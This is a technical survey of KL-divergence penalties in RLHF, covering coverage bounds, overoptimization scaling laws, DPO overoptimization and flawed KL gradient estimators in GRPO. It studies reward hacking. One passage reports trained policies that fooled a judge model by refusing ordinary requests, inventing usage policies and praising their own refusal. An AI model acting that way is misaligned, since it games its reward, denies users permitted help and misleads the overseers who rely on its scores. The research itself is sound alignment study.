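When the models that generated a public comparison dataset are unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues fit the reference to the preferred completions. Whether this restores the assumption depends on how good the fit is.

A perfect fit would come close. The preferred completion is one of the two in its pair, so its probability of being y is at most twice the average probability μ(y). A reference that matched the preferred completions exactly would satisfy π_ref ≤ 2μ, and therefore

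1 + χ²(π‖μ) ≤ 2 (1 + χ²(π‖π_ref)).

Ignoring the losing completions therefore worsens coverage by at most a factor of 2. The more serious problem is that supervised training doesn't produce a perfect fit, because it hardly penalizes a model for writing text that μ never produces. Tang and colleagues fitted their starting model to both preferred and rejected responses, which removes the factor of 2 but leaves this problem.

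### A reference as the place where the proxy works

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the reference a role that doesn't depend on whether it wrote the data. The paper defines a correlated proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over a base policy's behavior, and reward hacking as what occurs when optimizing that proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earns.

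To see how a guarantee follows, rescale the proxy reward p and the true reward t so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under π_ref, and let ρ be their correlation. Then

p = ρt + √(1 − ρ²) w,

where w is uncorrelated with t and has the same mean and standard deviation. By the chi-squared bound, the average of w under π is at most √χ²(π‖π_ref), so

E_π[t] ≥ ( E_π[p] − √( (1 − ρ²) χ²(π‖π_ref) ) ) / ρ.

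Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst true reward that is compatible with a given correlation, and get a somewhat stronger bound:

E_π[t] ≥ ρ E_π[p] − √(1 − ρ²) √( χ²(π‖π_ref) − E_π[p]² ).

If the correlation is 0.9 and the proxy is Gaussian under the reference, a KL-penalized optimum that raises the proxy by one standard deviation has a KL of 0.5 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 1.7. The two bounds then guarantee that the true reward rises by at least 0.48 and 0.53 standard deviations, respectively. Raising the proxy by two standard deviations takes 2 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 54, and both bounds fall to about −1.3. Even with an excellent reward model, the bounds stop guaranteeing an improvement somewhere between 0.5 and 2 nats.

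Whatever data the reward model was trained on, a developer could check the correlation directly by sampling from the reference and having people rate the samples. But the correlation provides no information about responses that the reference never gives, and Liu and colleagues note that the true reward of those responses can be arbitrarily bad.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested chi-squared and KL penalties on a language model, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the starting model and 9.16 with no penalty. The difference between the two medians is smaller than the variation among the KL runs.

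In tasks with many steps, the choice of which distributions to compare mattered more than the choice of divergence. In a simulation of insulin dosing, penalizing changes in the probabilities of individual actions did not improve on the base policy, because slightly smaller doses add up to very different glucose levels. Penalizing changes in how often the policy reached each state and took each action there cut the loss by about a third with either divergence. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two penalties are the same.

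### Fast rates for the penalized objective

Several recent analyses are much more favorable to the KL penalty. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* proves that the number of samples needed to come within ε of the optimum can grow as 1/ε, whereas ordinary bandit learning requires 1/ε². This doesn't contradict the counterexample, because the two results measure different things. The fast rates concern regularized regret, the gap between a policy's penalized objective and the highest possible value of that objective. For the true reward, this gap is exactly

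β KL(π‖π_opt),

where π_opt is the KL-penalized optimum. If the reward model has small errors e, the policy that is optimal for its scores has a gap of about Var(e)/(2β), with the variance taken under π_opt. Estimation errors shrink like 1/√n, so their variance, and with it the gap, shrinks like 1/n.

These results still depend on where the data came from. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, the initial data comes from the reference, which must cover every possible response, and a later stage adds samples gathered online. Coverage here means that if two candidate reward functions nearly agree on the reference's responses, they can't disagree much elsewhere. This is more realistic than a limit on probability ratios because it accounts for a reward model's ability to generalize.

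In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) use pessimism so that the data need only cover π_opt. They assume "for simplicity" that the reference generated the dataset. With a chi-squared penalty, they get the fast rate without pessimism or a coverage condition, though the reference must still have generated the data.

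Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, make the same assumption about the data and show when the fast rate holds. With S contexts, A actions and a maximum ratio C of π_opt to the reference, the rate is 1/n only if β is at least about √(SAC/n). For smaller β, the rate is the usual 1/√n, and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. According to their comparison with earlier work, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* does not need pessimism, but its bound contains a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends the fast rate to the reversed penalty, KL(π_ref‖π), when the data cover the optimal policy.

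A bound on regularized regret can be converted into one on true reward. For any policy π′,

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ β KL(π′‖π_ref) + regularized regret of π̂.

More data shrinks only the last term. To shrink the other term, a developer has to lower β, which moves π_opt further from the reference and can make its coverage much worse. In the four-response example, a small β makes π_opt answer B almost every time. The reference gives B a probability of only 1/(2n), so the ratio C is close to 2n and grows in proportion to the dataset.

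## Overoptimization measured against KL

Even with an excellent reward model, the correlation bounds stop guaranteeing an improvement at a KL divergence somewhere below 2 nats. Yet OpenAI's final 1.3B summarization policy was 18 nats from its reference, and labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. Several teams have plotted quality against KL to find out how far a policy can move from its reference before optimizing the reward model stops improving quality.

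### What labelers preferred

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against their third reward model with different penalty strengths, and asked labelers to compare the results with summaries written by the Reddit posters. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, human preference fell while the reward model kept predicting gains. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

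The paper's appendix shows samples from a policy at a KL of 250 nats. Each summary has at most 48 tokens, so the KL averages more than 5 nats per token, and a typical token is about 180 times less likely under the reference than under the policy. The summaries were long, poor and full of quirks, though they still reflected "the rough gist of the post".

We can't tell from this curve whether a penalty toward the source of the training data would have worked better, because none of the responses in the third reward model's comparisons came from the reference.

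The reward model remained fairly reliable at moderate distances from the reference. The final 6.7B reward model agreed with labelers 70 percent of the time on pairs of summaries from the 6.7B reference, and 62 percent of the time on pairs from the tuned policy, 14 nats away. The labelers' agreement with each other also fell, from 71 to 60 percent, so the tuned policy's summaries were probably just harder to tell apart.

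The reference's own log probability was a worse predictor of labelers' preferences. Its agreement with them fell from 54 to 47 percent, which is about chance. The KL penalty includes a bonus for this log probability, so by 14 nats that bonus no longer tended to favor the summary labelers preferred. The penalty could still limit how far the policy moved.

### The KL of best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a convenient way to study overoptimization, because it needs no training and its KL follows the simple formula given earlier. To derive it, let u be the fraction of the reference's responses that score below a given response. Under the reference, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has density nu^(n−1) instead, so the log ratio of the two policies is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. The average of ln u under best-of-n is −1/n, which gives

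KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000.

The derivation assumes that the n samples are all different. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula is only an upper bound. If a model answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability, best-of-n can at most make one answer certain, so its KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ when no response has a probability above δ. This is negligible for long texts, but for prompts with short answers the formula can overstate how far best-of-n has moved from the reference model.

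Best-of-n also bounds probability ratios, which a KL limit alone doesn't do. No response can become more than n times as likely as it was under the reference model. A bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) implies that 1 + χ² is at most n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. At n = 60,000 this limit is about 30,000, while 1 + χ² must be at least 22,000 for any policy with the same KL. So best-of-n has close to the smallest chi-squared divergence possible for its KL, which reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee.

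### A gold reward model in place of people

Human labels are too expensive for measuring many curves precisely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced human labelers with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. The 1.2-billion-parameter policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labeled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy, by best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

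"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" sets the KL penalty to zero in its main PPO runs and uses KL only as a measurement. It works with d = √KL because rewards grow roughly in proportion to d at first. We would expect this from the change-of-measure inequality, which limits the gain to a multiple of √KL when rewards are Gaussian.

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With the initial policy's average score set to zero, two simple formulas fit the curves. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy, and this β is unrelated to the penalty strength.

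| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the peak KL | 7.4 times the peak KL |

Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives the peaks. (A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

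Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new scores well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated well, but its slope becomes infinite at the starting point. The researchers tried formulas without this flaw, but these fit or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra parameter.

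For a comparison with off-policy learning, the most important part of the design is that the researchers measured KL from the same policy that wrote the responses being compared. Unlike the references in the 2020 summarization project, this policy had written all of them. The labels also contained no noise. The gold score still peaked and fell, so overoptimization doesn't require a mismatch between the reference and the sources of the compared responses.

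This doesn't contradict the chi-squared bound, which allows an average error of up to √(1 + χ²) times the proxy's typical error on its own data. For best-of-n at n = 60,000, that factor is about 173.

### One question, many samples

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. Results for a single prompt are much messier, as one of the paper's examples shows. It uses a proxy with 12 million parameters and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as the prompt.

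| n | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy seems to have learned to give high scores to answers that sound like encyclopedia entries. The gold model also makes mistakes, scoring the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge. The experiment defines the gold score as the truth, so the curves don't measure any gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their work, and add that correlation between the gold and proxy models might make the synthetic results differ from real ones.

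### How much of a margin a KL limit provides

If the formulas hold, going to twice the KL at which the gain peaks loses 8 percent of the maximum gain with reinforcement learning and 17 percent with best-of-n, whatever the values of α and β. A developer can therefore work with a rough estimate of where the peak lies.

It is hard to know even roughly where the peak lies. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across proxy reward model sizes, while β fell as the proxy grew. The peak distance depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats. A KL limit that suited one reward model may therefore be far too loose or too strict for another.

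Policy size mattered less. A 6B policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2B one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are a weak basis for predictions about much larger models.

The two coefficients may reflect different kinds of error. In the earlier example with independent Gaussian error, the gold score kept rising at half the proxy's rate. Such noise can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy from the start, but not why it later falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, as in the earlier example of a reward model that kept favoring longer summaries. Kwa and colleagues also suspect this kind of dependence between error and quality.

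### The same KL can mean different amounts of optimization

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning with PPO moved much farther from the reference model in KL than best-of-n did to reach the same proxy score. The two methods' gold scores looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score than against KL, although PPO reached a higher gold peak. Stiennon and colleagues had noticed the difference in KL in 2020. At a given average reward, their labelers found PPO and best-of-n summaries similarly good, but the PPO policies were farther from the reference.

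Much of PPO's KL apparently comes from changes that have no effect on reward. Suppose the reference writes "do not" or "don't" with equal probability, and a tuned policy always writes "don't". Ten such choices in one response add 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 nats, without making the response any better or worse. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples adds less KL than that. A well-aimed change can also do a lot of damage while adding little KL, as the heavy-tailed examples showed.

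The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains "KL distance" as a colloquial term for how far optimization has gone. KL can be used this way to compare runs of one method with one reward model, but not to compare different methods, which Gao and colleagues advise against.

The KL-penalized optimum has the highest proxy score possible at its KL. Best-of-n comes close to this optimum, but in these results PPO without a penalty falls well short of it, so a theorem about the optimum may describe the trained policy poorly.

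### The penalty acted like early stopping

In one experiment, Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty and varied its strength, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made KL level off sooner, and the gold score leveled off with it. But the gold score at a given KL was the same with or without a penalty. A developer could therefore have reached the same gold score by running PPO without a penalty and stopping at the KL where the penalized run leveled off.

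The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably raise the gold score, so the gap between the two widened. The extra proxy score came from the policy exploiting the proxy.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", and they mostly used PPO's defaults. The result also comes from one pair of model sizes. Laidlaw and colleagues, by contrast, got a much higher true reward with a KL penalty than without one. The two results are compatible because an unpenalized run that continues too long can go far past the point where its true reward peaks.

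PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from the rollout policy, π_old. This limit slows the growth of KL from the initial policy and seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did. The researchers say they don't know why.

Gao and colleagues also estimate how much fresh labels could help. Suppose a developer covers a total distance d in k equal stages and, before each one, trains a new proxy on newly labeled responses from the current policy. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score increases by βd ln k. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and a KL of 20 nats, four stages would raise the score from about 1.8 to about 4.3. This is probably too optimistic. The formula has an infinite slope at zero, which implies that ever shorter stages would bring unlimited gains, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail below some minimum distance.

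### How much KL a dataset can support

Larger datasets also delayed overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies of Gao and colleagues predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes through the same comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

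Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the achievable gain. They imagine a large pool of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. A dataset contains M comparisons, and whoever chose the pairs knew nothing about the rewards. The reference also picks responses without knowing their rewards. Then any policy with a KL of at most K from the reference gains at most

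σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

The proof combines two upper bounds. The first, σ√(2K), comes from applying the change-of-measure inequality to the gold reward instead of the error. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The dataset contains no information about the rest, so choosing from them yields only the average reward. At best, the policy finds the highest of about 2pM Gaussian draws, and the expected maximum of N draws is at most σ√(2 ln N).

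If p = 0.01, then 300,000 comparisons limit the gain to 4.2σ, and ten times as many raise the limit only to 4.7σ.

A policy can come close to this limit in favorable cases. In the construction by Aouad and colleagues, the dataset compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, revealing their full ranking. The policy draws about e^K of the ones that suit the prompt and takes the best. For large M and K, the upper and lower limits differ by a factor of at most about √2. The upper limit holds no matter who wrote the compared responses. But the construction uses a reference that chooses only among responses in the dataset whenever it can, so coverage is still needed to reach the limit.

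Aouad and colleagues derive from this result that the KL budget K should be set near ln(pM). With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, that is 8 nats. A smaller budget misses possible gains, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

Overoptimization doesn't follow from the theory, however. The theory's proxy is the expected gold reward given the data, so the policy's average proxy score always equals its average gold score. Raising K beyond the recommended budget can therefore stop improving the average gold score, but it can't lower it. The drop that Gao and colleagues measured must come from proxies that differ from this expectation, and the theory doesn't predict how steep the drop will be.

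### Testing the square-root law

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Here too, the reference, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote all of the comparison data. It produced 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score at any n.

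For the 0.6B proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) fit these peaks with R² = 0.992, compared with 0.80 for a line in √M and 0.57 for a line in M. The returns to more data diminish roughly logarithmically.

The evidence for the square root is weaker. A linear fit in ln M reached an R² of 0.990, and a statistical test couldn't distinguish it from the square-root fit. As M grows from 600 to 300,000, √(ln M) only rises from 2.5 to 3.6, and over such a short range it is almost a linear function of ln M. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, the tests favored the square root. When noise changed a third of the labels, the 0.6B results fit ln M slightly better.

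Reweighting the reference's samples by the exponential formula for the KL-penalized optimum gave similar results. These experiments did not test the law with human labels or by training a policy.

These fits concern the size of the best gain, not the KL at which it occurs, so they support the advice about K only indirectly. Applying the rule also requires knowing p, a stylized quantity that nobody has measured for a real dataset. Even with p = 1, the rule would give a budget of only about 11 nats for the 64,709 comparisons used to train OpenAI's final summarization reward models. The tuned policies reached 14 and 18 nats and were clearly better than their references. They might have been even better at 11 nats, but much of PPO's KL comes from changes that don't affect reward, so a budget derived for efficient selection may be too small for it.

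### Comparison with a PAC-Bayes bound

London and Sandler's PAC-Bayes bound also ties the acceptable KL to the amount of data. The gap in their bound depends mainly on KL divided by the number of log entries, so doubling the entries allows about twice the KL for the same gap. Under the rule K ≈ ln(pM), doubling the number of comparisons allows only 0.7 nats more.

The difference arises because the two KLs measure different things. The PAC-Bayes KL compares whole rules and limits how closely the learner can have fitted the noise in its log, and each additional entry makes that noise harder to fit. In Aouad and colleagues' result, the KL compares distributions over responses to one prompt and measures how selective the policy is. Selecting the best of twice as many candidates adds only ln 2 to this KL.

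London and Sandler give a lower bound on the true reward of a particular policy, calculated from its logged results, while the formula with ln(1 + 2pM) gives an upper bound on what any policy could gain. A policy can satisfy both K and the upper bound and still be worse than the reference, so staying within the recommended budget does not guarantee an improvement.

### Methods without a separate reward model

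Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also has this problem, even though it never queries a reward model on new responses. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on OpenAI's summarization comparisons, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven penalty strengths for each method, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

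As the penalty weakened and KL grew, the win rate again rose and then fell. With weak penalties, it often peaked after only a quarter of the training data, then declined while KL kept rising. The 1B model reached much higher KLs than the larger models and deteriorated almost immediately. IPO limited KL best, and the 6.9B model trained with it showed little or no overoptimization.

The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fit these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in √KL, fit about equally well. The data confirm that win rates rise and then fall as KL grows, but they don't show which of the two formulas is right.

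Again, none of the compared summaries came from the reference models, so KL didn't measure distance from the data. DPO also has the weakness that Song and colleagues described, since its loss doesn't restrain the policy on responses outside the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues add that conflicting labels make this worse. If two labelers disagree about which of two responses is better, a policy that almost always gives a third, unjudged response can have the same minimum loss as one that splits its probability evenly between the two.

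This makes overoptimization hard to spot from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, a policy's win rate had little or no relation to how accurately its implied rewards ranked the comparisons. The same was true for IPO within each model size. A developer has to evaluate new responses to find where the win rate peaks.

### Newer judges and larger models

The gold score also rises and then falls when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that a model checks one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained an 8B model on medical questions and tested it on a different, harder medical benchmark. The gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. These curves use training steps instead of KL, so they show that the problem persists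 with rubric rewards but not at what KL distance it occurs.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with larger models. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from Tülu 3's comparison data, and they trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on these scores. They used only responses from Tülu 3's pool of other models, excluding those from its own supervised model. The policies had 4 to 8 billion parameters.

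Some of the judges gave a score immediately, and policies trained against them overoptimized in the usual way. A KL penalty didn't improve the results, so Liu and colleagues left it out by default. Other judges learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. Policies trained against these judges reached very high gold scores.

The researchers read the responses and found that the policies had learned to fool the gold judge, although on a plot the result would look like the end of overoptimization. A typical response refused the request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and declared the refusal appropriate. The gold judge rewarded this, and so did GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, where an 8B policy trained only against a 4B judge beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 percent of creative writing comparisons.

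## GRPO and the estimation of KL from sampled tokens

The bounds and curves so far treat the KL divergence between policy and reference as a known number, but training software can only estimate it from the tokens the policy samples. Training updates the policy using the gradient of the penalty, and an estimate can have the right value but the gradient of a different quantity. GRPO, which much recent training uses, has a penalty of this kind. Training therefore often penalizes a different quantity from the KL in the theorems.

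### Three estimators

An exact calculation would sum over every possible text. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out that this set is infinite and that we shouldn't expect an efficient shortcut for neural networks. The divergence does split into tokens:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ Σₜ KL( π(·|y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_ref(·|y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ].

Each term compares two distributions over the next token, which we can compute exactly. But the average is over all the prefixes that π might generate, so estimating it still requires sampling.

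Most training software uses one of three estimators that John Schulman described in a blog post. Let u = π_ref/π be the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a sampled token. Then

k1 = −ln u,  k2 = ½(ln u)²,  k3 = u − 1 − ln u.

The average of k1 is the KL by definition, although single values can be negative. k3 adds u − 1 to k1. This term averages zero under π because the reference's probabilities add up to one, so k3 has the same average as k1, but its values are never negative. The average of k2 is not exactly the KL, but it is close when the policies are similar.

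In the earlier two-response example, with one token per response, the policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives each 0.5.

| Estimator | Value if A | Value if B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.66 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.34 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.67 |

In this example k3 is no less noisy than k1, although developers often choose it because it is supposed to be. The term it adds to k1, u − 1, is negatively correlated with k1 and so cancels its noise, but k3 adds too much of it. Adding 0.49 times (u − 1) would remove the noise completely. k3 works much better when the policies are close. If the policy gives A a probability of 0.55, the standard deviation is 0.1 for k1 and 0.0007 for k3.

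When the policies are far apart, k3 can be much worse than k1, because the variance of u is the chi-squared divergence of the reference from the policy. Amini and colleagues measured this on a GPT-2 model they had tuned to write positive movie reviews. They applied the estimators to whole texts, with 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. The KL was 6.76 nats, and with one sample per prompt, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.16 for k1 and 2.54 for k3.

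k3 also averaged 6.28 instead of 6.76, which Amini and colleagues attribute to numerical instability. Missing samples could have the same effect. The average of u is 1 only if it includes negative reviews that the original model often wrote and the tuned one almost never writes, and 4,000 samples may contain too few of them.

Their own estimator samples a text from the policy, calculates the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each position, and adds these up. It has the right average, is never negative, and its variance is never higher than k1's. In the same test, its standard deviation was 0.11. They trained 18 models with this estimator and 18 with k1, using various penalty strengths. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL, 76 percent were trained with the new estimator.

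### Two ways to lose part of the gradient

Let s = ∇ ln π(y) be the direction in which the parameters should move to make the sampled token y more likely. The average of s under π is zero, because raising some probabilities lowers others by the same total. For any estimator k,

∇ E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k s].

The term E_π[∇k] comes from the change in k on fixed samples, and E_π[k s] comes from the change in how likely the policy is to produce each sample. For k1, the gradient ∇k1 = s has mean zero under π, so the true gradient of the KL is E_π[k1 s].

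Training code usually calculates only one of the two terms. Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that adding k to the loss and letting the software differentiate it gives E_π[∇k], because the software treats the samples as fixed. Subtracting k from the reward instead gives E_π[k s], because reinforcement learning multiplies the reward by s and treats the reward itself as a constant.

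The penalty therefore has an average gradient of zero when k1 is in the loss, so it adds only noise. Putting k1 in the reward instead gives the correct gradient. Putting k2 in the loss also does, since ∇k2 = k1 s, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL.

For k3 in the loss, ∇k3 = (1 − u)s. The average of s is zero, and averaging u·s over samples from π is the same as averaging s over samples from the reference, so

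E_π[∇k3] = −E_ref[s] = ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

This is the gradient of the KL in the opposite direction. For k3 in the reward, the same steps give

E_π[k3 s] = ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

The penalty then discourages one divergence and encourages the other. The table shows the average gradients in the two-token example with respect to the difference between the logits of A and B. A positive gradient means the penalty lowers the probability of A from 0.9 toward the reference model's 0.5.

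| Estimator and placement | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| True gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) | 0.198 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.198 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.400 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.198 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.202 |

Putting k3 in the reward makes A even more likely, so the penalty drives the policy away from the reference.

### What GRPO penalizes

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores them. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response receives this same advantage. GRPO adds a KL penalty to the loss, using the k3 estimator for each token. InstructGPT instead subtracted the log ratio, k1, from the reward.

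GRPO's penalty thus acts like KL(π_ref‖π), which protects against reward errors much less than KL(π‖π_ref) does. Like supervised training, it hardly penalizes the policy for adding text that the reference would never generate.

The optimal policies differ accordingly. For a single choice among responses, Tang and Munos give the optimum under the reversed penalty as

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

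where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. In an earlier example, the reference gave one response in a hundred million samples, the reward model scored it 2 and everything else 0, and β was 0.1. The ordinary KL penalty let that response reach a probability of 83 percent. Under the reversed penalty it reaches 95 percent, and it would still reach 95 percent if the reference gave it once in 10²⁰ samples. The ordinary penalty would keep a response that rare below one in a hundred billion.

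The factor 1 − u in k3's gradient explains the difference. If a token is a million times more likely under the policy than under the reference, the correct gradient has a factor of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, but the factor in k3's gradient can't exceed 1. This problem is hard to see in training statistics because the average of k3 is still a correct estimate of KL(π‖π_ref), even though the penalty acts on a different quantity.

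The direction matters little when the divergence is small. When the policy gives A a probability of 0.55, the two gradients are 0.0497 and 0.0500. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with a weak penalty, k3 in the loss and a correct gradient also led to similar rewards at a given KL. They then trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B one by minimizing the KL between them, which starts out large. The correct gradient reduced the KL steadily, while k3 in the loss reduced it only a little.

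GRPO's penalty also ignores the effect of each token on later ones. Suppose a policy and its reference agree on the first token, choosing A or B with equal probability. After A they continue to agree, and after B they diverge. The policy could lower its KL by choosing A more often, but a penalty applied to each token separately has no gradient on the first token, where the two already agree. The full gradient multiplies each token's s by the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end of the text:

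∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ Σₜ ( Σ_{j≥t} ln( π(yⱼ|y₁…yⱼ₋₁)/π_ref(yⱼ|y₁…yⱼ₋₁) ) ) sₜ ].

GRPO calculates the reversed KL at each token, on prefixes sampled from π. Tang and Munos point out that the resulting gradient is not the gradient of any standard divergence between distributions over whole responses. The optimal policy formula, the change-of-measure inequality and the regret bounds all concern KL(π‖π_ref) over whole responses, so they don't apply to a policy trained with this penalty.

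Applying k3 to whole texts instead is impractical, because u is then a product over all the tokens and can become enormous, like the importance weights for logged texts. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in diffusion language models, which don't generate text from left to right and so have no natural token probabilities. On Sudoku puzzles, training with k3 stalled at a low reward and training with k1 collapsed. Training with k2, which contains no exponential, was stable and reached the highest reward.

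### Does the correct gradient train better models?

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with automatically checked answers, at penalty strengths from 0.05 to 1.

The two placements with the worst gradients disrupted training. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every penalty strength. With k1 in the loss, it was unstable at some strengths for Qwen and at all but one for Llama. In the stable runs, Qwen performed about as well as without a penalty, which is expected because the penalty's average gradient is zero.

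Training was stable with both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward gave better results. At a strength of 0.05, Qwen scored 6 percent higher on mathematics and 19 percent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. Llama scored 16 and 4 percent higher, respectively.

Part of this advantage may come from comparing the two placements at the same β. Their gradients differ in size, as in the two-token example, and weaker penalties gave better results in both. Shah and colleagues measured the reversed KL and the randomness of the policies' outputs, but neither measurement explained the difference in performance. Still, another experiment supports the gradient explanation. Adding an estimator to both the reward and the loss restores both terms of the gradient, and k3 used this way outperformed k3 in the loss alone.

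Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, achieve the same correction with one factor. They multiply k3 by r = π/[π], where the brackets mean that the software treats the denominator as a constant. The value of r is always 1, but its gradient is s, so

∇(r k3) = k3 s + (1 − u)s = k1 s.

In the two-token example, this adds −0.202 and 0.400 to give the correct 0.198.

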